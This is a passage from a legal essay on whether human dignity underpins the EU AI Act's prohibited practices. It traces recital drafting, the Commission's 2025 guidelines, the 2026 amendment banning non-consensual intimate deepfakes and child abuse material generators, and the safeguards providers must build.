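| Biometric categorisation | No ban | Violates **dignity**; intrusion, discrimination | None given |
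| Crime prediction | No ban | Violates **dignity**; presumption of innocence, discrimination | Presumption of innocence |
| Scraping of facial images | No ban | Mass surveillance, privacy | Mass surveillance, privacy |
| Emotion recognition | No ban | Weak science, risk of abuse | Weak science, discrimination, unequal power |

Parliament gave dignity as a specific reason for three bans. The final Act keeps it as a specific reason only for the ban on social scoring, where the Commission had already used it in 2021, and the negotiators restored the qualifier "may" there. The general sentence in Recital 28 kept dignity first in its list throughout. Parliament's only lasting change to how that sentence judges the practices was to call them "abusive" as well as harmful.

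Parliament's Article 4a included a commitment to respect dignity, which also ended up in the preamble. In recital 27, the legislators attribute it to the expert group's 2019 guidelines and describe the group's principles as non-binding.

Biometric categorisation is the most striking case. In the final recital 30, the legislators state that these systems "should be prohibited" and then describe what the ban does not cover, such as sorting images by hair or eye colour. They deleted Parliament's reasons without replacing them, although the purpose of a recital is to give reasons. A judge deciding a borderline case can rely only on the general sentence in recital 28.

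For crime prediction, the legislators kept Parliament's appeal to the presumption of innocence but dropped dignity. They wrote that people should "always be judged on their actual behaviour", and never on a prediction drawn solely from things like their nationality, their debts or their type of car. The published law keeps this wording at the start of recital 42 (*AI Act*, edition by the German data protection adviser Externer Datenschutzbeauftragter Dresden). The idea is close to what the Commission and the data protection authorities had said about dignity, that the police should treat a suspect as an individual who makes choices, so dignity may still have influenced the recital.

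In recital 44, the legislators justified the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education partly by the imbalance of power in those settings, a reason Parliament had not given. That imbalance does not explain why the ban is limited to those settings, since a border guard has at least as much power over an asylum seeker as a manager has over an employee.

The negotiators may have removed dignity from the text on purpose, and they had a reason to. If they had written that sorting people by protected characteristics violates human dignity, and then allowed it for disability or migration status, they would have invited an obvious objection. The same objection would apply to calling crime prediction a violation of dignity and then allowing it when it only supports an officer's own assessment.

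A more benign explanation is that the lawyers preferred a right with a settled meaning. Courts have applied the presumption of innocence for decades, whereas the right to dignity had hardly any case law in the EU. This could explain recital 42, but not recital 30, where no other right replaced dignity.

The order of events is clearer than the motive. The presidency wrote that the negotiators settled all political questions by 8 December 2023, then did further technical work in January 2024 to align the recitals with the articles. They were therefore still aligning the stated reasons with the bans after agreeing on the bans themselves. The two references to dignity disappeared between Parliament's vote in June 2023 and the text of 26 January 2024, though not necessarily in the last month. Parliament approved the agreed law on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according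 to the later entry in the procedure file for the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

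## How much work does dignity do in the bans as they now stand?

In the recitals of the 2024 Act, legislators gave dignity as a specific reason for only one ban, the one on social scoring. In February 2025 the European Commission added it as a reason for four more in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). These guidelines, some 135 pages of advice on how to read Article 5, appeared two days after the bans began to apply. They are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission wrote them for the authorities that enforce the bans and the firms that must comply. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, repeats their account of dignity almost word for word.

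The February text was formally a draft. The European Commission (2025) explained in a covering communication that it was approving the content first because translation would take time. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) dates the final adoption to July 2025. In June 2026, the European Commission's download page, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), listed no later edition.

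### Dignity in the Commission's guidelines

Dignity has its largest role in the passage on manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. Legislators had objected in recital 29 that manipulation undermines autonomy and free choice. The European Commission went further and wrote that the two bans aim to protect the right to human dignity in Article 1 of the Charter, which "includes individual autonomy as an essential aspect". It added that the bans should prevent AI systems that "reduce individuals to mere tools for achieving certain ends", which restates the object formula without naming it. The passage also revives the link between dignity and autonomy from the expert group's 2018 draft.

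The Commission cited the right to dignity for social scoring, as legislators had already done. For emotion recognition, it listed dignity, privacy and freedom of thought as the rights most at risk, although recital 44 refers only to rights and freedoms in general. Recital 30 gives no reason for banning biometric categorisation, but the Commission wrote that systems that group people by race or by sexual or political orientation "violate human dignity", the same words Parliament had used in 2023.

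The Commission did not do the same for crime prediction, where it only repeated the principle in recital 42 that people should be judged on their actual behaviour. This is odd, because the data protection authorities, and the Commission itself in its 2021 analysis, had argued more fully from dignity against that practice than against most others. For face scraping and live biometric identification, the Commission also kept to the reasons in the recitals, mainly privacy and the feeling of being under surveillance.

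Dignity has less influence on the Commission's examples. A call centre may not use voice analysis to track whether its employees are angry, but Article 5 lets it use the same technology on its customers. A supermarket may not use cameras to monitor whether its staff are happy, but it may scan customers for signs that someone is about to commit a robbery, if it has safeguards and excludes staff. Customers have as much dignity as employees, so the distinction rests on the employer's power over its staff, which is the reason given in recital 44. The Commission has to follow the wording of the article in any case.

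The Commission also advises authorities to read the bans narrowly, because violations interfere the most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines. It wants the medical and safety exceptions for emotion recognition read narrowly too, so an employer may not use the technology to detect burnout. But its reason for the latter is the Act's aim of protecting fundamental rights in general, and it doesn't single out dignity.

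### Can an inviolable right come with a threshold?

On the strict view, a practice that violates dignity should never be allowed. The ban on manipulation is less strict. It applies only when someone supplies or uses an AI system that employs subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, these materially distort people's behaviour, and this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission advises authorities to judge whether harm is significant by considering its severity and scale, how vulnerable the victims are, and whether the effects last. Bruises or temporary discomfort will usually not count as significant harm.

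Under the object formula, using a person as a mere tool is wrong whether or not it causes injury. An app that tricks someone into spending a few euros treats that person as a tool, but the ban probably does not cover it. In the Omega case, the German court found an affront to dignity in a game that injured nobody. The Commission names physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main types. Its 2020 White Paper had listed harm to dignity as a separate kind of damage.

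In *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, the legal scholar García Majado distinguishes absolute from relative bans. A ban is absolute if it covers a type of system whatever its effects, and relative if it depends on what the system does to people or what its user wants to achieve. The table shows her distinction alongside the Commission's reasons.

| Ban | Type of ban (García Majado) | Dignity as a specific reason in the 2025 guidelines? |
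|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Relative | Yes |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | Relative | Yes |
| Social scoring | Relative | Yes |
| Crime prediction | Absolute | No |
| Scraping of facial images | Absolute | No |
| Emotion recognition | Absolute | Yes |
| Biometric categorisation | Absolute | Yes |
| Live biometric identification | Relative | No |

The Commission cites dignity for three of the four relative bans and two of the four absolute ones. If dignity worked as an absolute limit, one would expect the Commission to cite it mostly for the absolute bans.

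A good reply to this objection is that legislators can name a value in a recital and protect it only in part in the article. They may ban the worst offences against dignity in one law and leave the rest to other rules. A system that Article 5 does not ban can still break data protection, consumer protection or discrimination law. García Majado gives the example of the Spanish supermarket chain Mercadona, which used face recognition to keep out people under restraining orders. The ban on live identification covers only law enforcement, but the Spanish data protection authority penalised the company under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

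The reply is most convincing for social scoring. A bank hardly degrades borrowers by rating their income. The legislators separated degrading scores from ordinary ones by banning only scores that lead to unrelated, unjustified or disproportionate treatment. That condition helps describe the violation of dignity, so applying it does not require weighing dignity against other interests.

Dignity explains the ban on manipulation less well, because the harm threshold depends on how badly the victims fared and has little to do with how they were treated. For live identification, legislators openly weighed competing interests and wrote in recital 33 that certain narrowly defined police uses outweigh the risks to fundamental rights. Only the general sentence in recital 28 connects that ban with dignity. It refers to dignity as a value, which may leave more room for compromise than the right in Article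 1.

### A ban built like a product rule

Most of the bans rest on the EU's power to regulate the internal market, and authorities enforce all of them with the methods of product safety law. National market surveillance authorities investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain.

The law's limits give some support to the objection that it protects the European market first and people second. A company in the EU may sell a banned system abroad, as long as nobody uses the results in the Union. García Majado cites two sales that the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius had described in 2021: the French firm Idemia supplied face recognition to Shanghai's public security bureau, and the Dutch firm Noldus supplied software that analyses facial expressions to China's Ministry of Public Security. Parliament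 tried and failed to ban such exports. For live identification, Article 5 forbids only use, so firms may sell the equipment within the EU as well. Intelligence agencies may use it, because the Act does not apply to national security.

These gaps are hard to derive from the equal worth of every person. The national security exemption at least has a basis in the treaties, which leave that field to the member states, while the export gap was a political choice.

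A law that regulates a market can still protect dignity, which justified a restriction on trade in Omega. Product rules can even apply earlier than criminal law, which usually takes effect once someone has already done wrong. A ban on selling a system lets an authority step in before the system reaches its first user, as the European Commission points out in connection with manipulation.

### Conditions that never mention dignity

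Officials who enforce a ban need conditions they can check, and none of the conditions in Article 5 refers to dignity. In its overview, the Bundesnetzagentur gives reasons for most of the bans, citing dignity where the Commission does, and then lists the conditions that must all be met for a ban to apply. Officials can work through such a list without deciding whether a practice degraded anyone.

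The idea of a "mere tool" would be a poor condition for a ban anyway, because every advertiser uses people as a means to profit. To separate persuasion from manipulation, the European Commission draws on EU consumer law and asks whether a technique would appreciably impair the decisions of an average member of the targeted group. The Commission leaves targeted advertising outside the ban on social scoring, as long as the advertiser uses relevant data, obeys other applicable laws and does not subject people to disproportionate treatment such as exploitative pricing.

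This need not count against dignity. A company that risks a fine of 7% of its turnover should be able to find out in advance what the law forbids, and judges have disagreed about the meaning of dignity for decades. In García Majado's account, the legislators assessed the risk themselves rather than leaving others to assess it in each case. They may have had dignity in mind when they wrote the conditions, which an authority then only has to apply.

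If so, dignity had most of its influence before the law existed, though it could still matter in close cases. García Majado notes that the relative bans give authorities wide discretion, especially when they must judge what a system is likely to cause. A judge unsure whether a harm is "significant" might take into account that the system treated its users as tools.

### The 2026 amendment

The Commission must assess every year whether the list of bans needs changing. It can change the list of high-risk uses itself, but not the list of bans, so every new ban requires a new law. According to García Majado, Nathalie Smuha and colleagues proposed in 2021 that the Commission be able to change the list of bans too.

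The first such law was the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 to simplify the Act, without any new prohibitions. The Council and Parliament each added one to their positions in March 2026. The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dates from 8 July 2026. It postpones the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it also adds to Article 5. The additions apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Guidelines for the application of the requirements of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a page by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka.

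One new provision bans AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The other bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. It makes an exception where national law recognises a defence, for example for police investigating a crime or testers checking whether a system complies with the ban.

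Dignity is prominent in the reasons given for the bans. In recital 11 of the European Union's amending law, legislators described non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence and abuse, and listed the victims' dignity first among the rights at risk, followed by autonomy, integrity and private life. They wrote that child sexual abuse material also poses "a grave risk to human dignity". In recital 14 they cited Article 1 of the Charter by number, along with seven other provisions, including the prohibition of degrading treatment and the rights of the child.

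The new bans fit this reasoning better than the ban on manipulation does, because a realistic fake is enough to trigger them, without proof of significant harm. Someone who uploads a classmate's photograph to a "nudification" app is also treating her as an object in a fairly literal sense.

The two provisions differ on consent. An adult can agree to a nude depiction, so that ban protects people's control over their own image. The expert group made a similar argument in 2018 when it derived informed consent from dignity. No one's consent can make child sexual abuse material lawful, so that ban is closer to the German court's view in Omega that people cannot waive their dignity.

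The legislators also did not try to ban every degrading picture. The new ban excludes cartoonish depictions, and realistic ones in which the intimate parts are covered and no sexual activity takes place. It therefore does not cover a fake photograph of a colleague in her underwear, even though the picture may humiliate her badly.

### How much must a provider prevent?

The rule for providers, those who develop and supply AI systems, is the hardest part to reconcile with an absolute limit. A provider may not supply a system intended to generate the prohibited material, so an app made for undressing people without their consent is banned outright. The European Union's amending law bans the supply of a general image generator, which has a different purpose, only under two conditions. The material must be a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can obtain without significant technical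 modification. The system must also lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent that result and to correct misuse that comes to light.

Legislators explained "reasonable" and "adequate" in recital 12. Measures should be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get round them. Examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse. When people get round the safeguards, the provider should take corrective measures, but how much the provider must do depends on the system and how it was released, for instance as open source.

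Suppose a provider has done all of this and a determined user still defeats the filters to make a fake of a real person. The user violates the ban on use. The Act exempts purely personal activity, but the European Commission considers that criminal activity never counts as purely personal. The provider has complied, as long as it responds adequately. The victim has suffered what legislators condemned in recital 11, and the system that produced the image may stay on the market.

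The legislators evidently accepted some risk to people's dignity to keep general image generators available. In recital 14 they defended the bans as proportionate limits on freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, arguing in part that providers of systems not intended for such material need only take reasonable and adequate measures.

This does not mean that they weighed dignity itself against business. Article 1 of the Charter requires that dignity be both respected and protected. Respecting dignity rules out certain acts, and the ban on use is strict in this sense because, apart from defences such as police work, it has no exception for people who set out to make the material. Protecting dignity means taking measures against violations by others, and those measures can be stronger or weaker. Similarly, the law does not prevent every assault, but that does not mean it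 permits assault. Proportionality then concerns the burden on companies, as it did in Omega.

This is a reasonable answer, but it means that dignity does little to define the provider's duty. Legislators can derive a ban on making such images from the Charter, but not a rule for how often a filter may fail. They tied that rule to the state of the art, which changes with the technology.

In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission had already interpreted the older bans as imposing a similar duty, expecting providers to build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against foreseeable misuse. Those guidelines do not cover the new prohibitions, as Latvijas Banka points out, so providers have to start from recital 12 to work out what "adequate" means.
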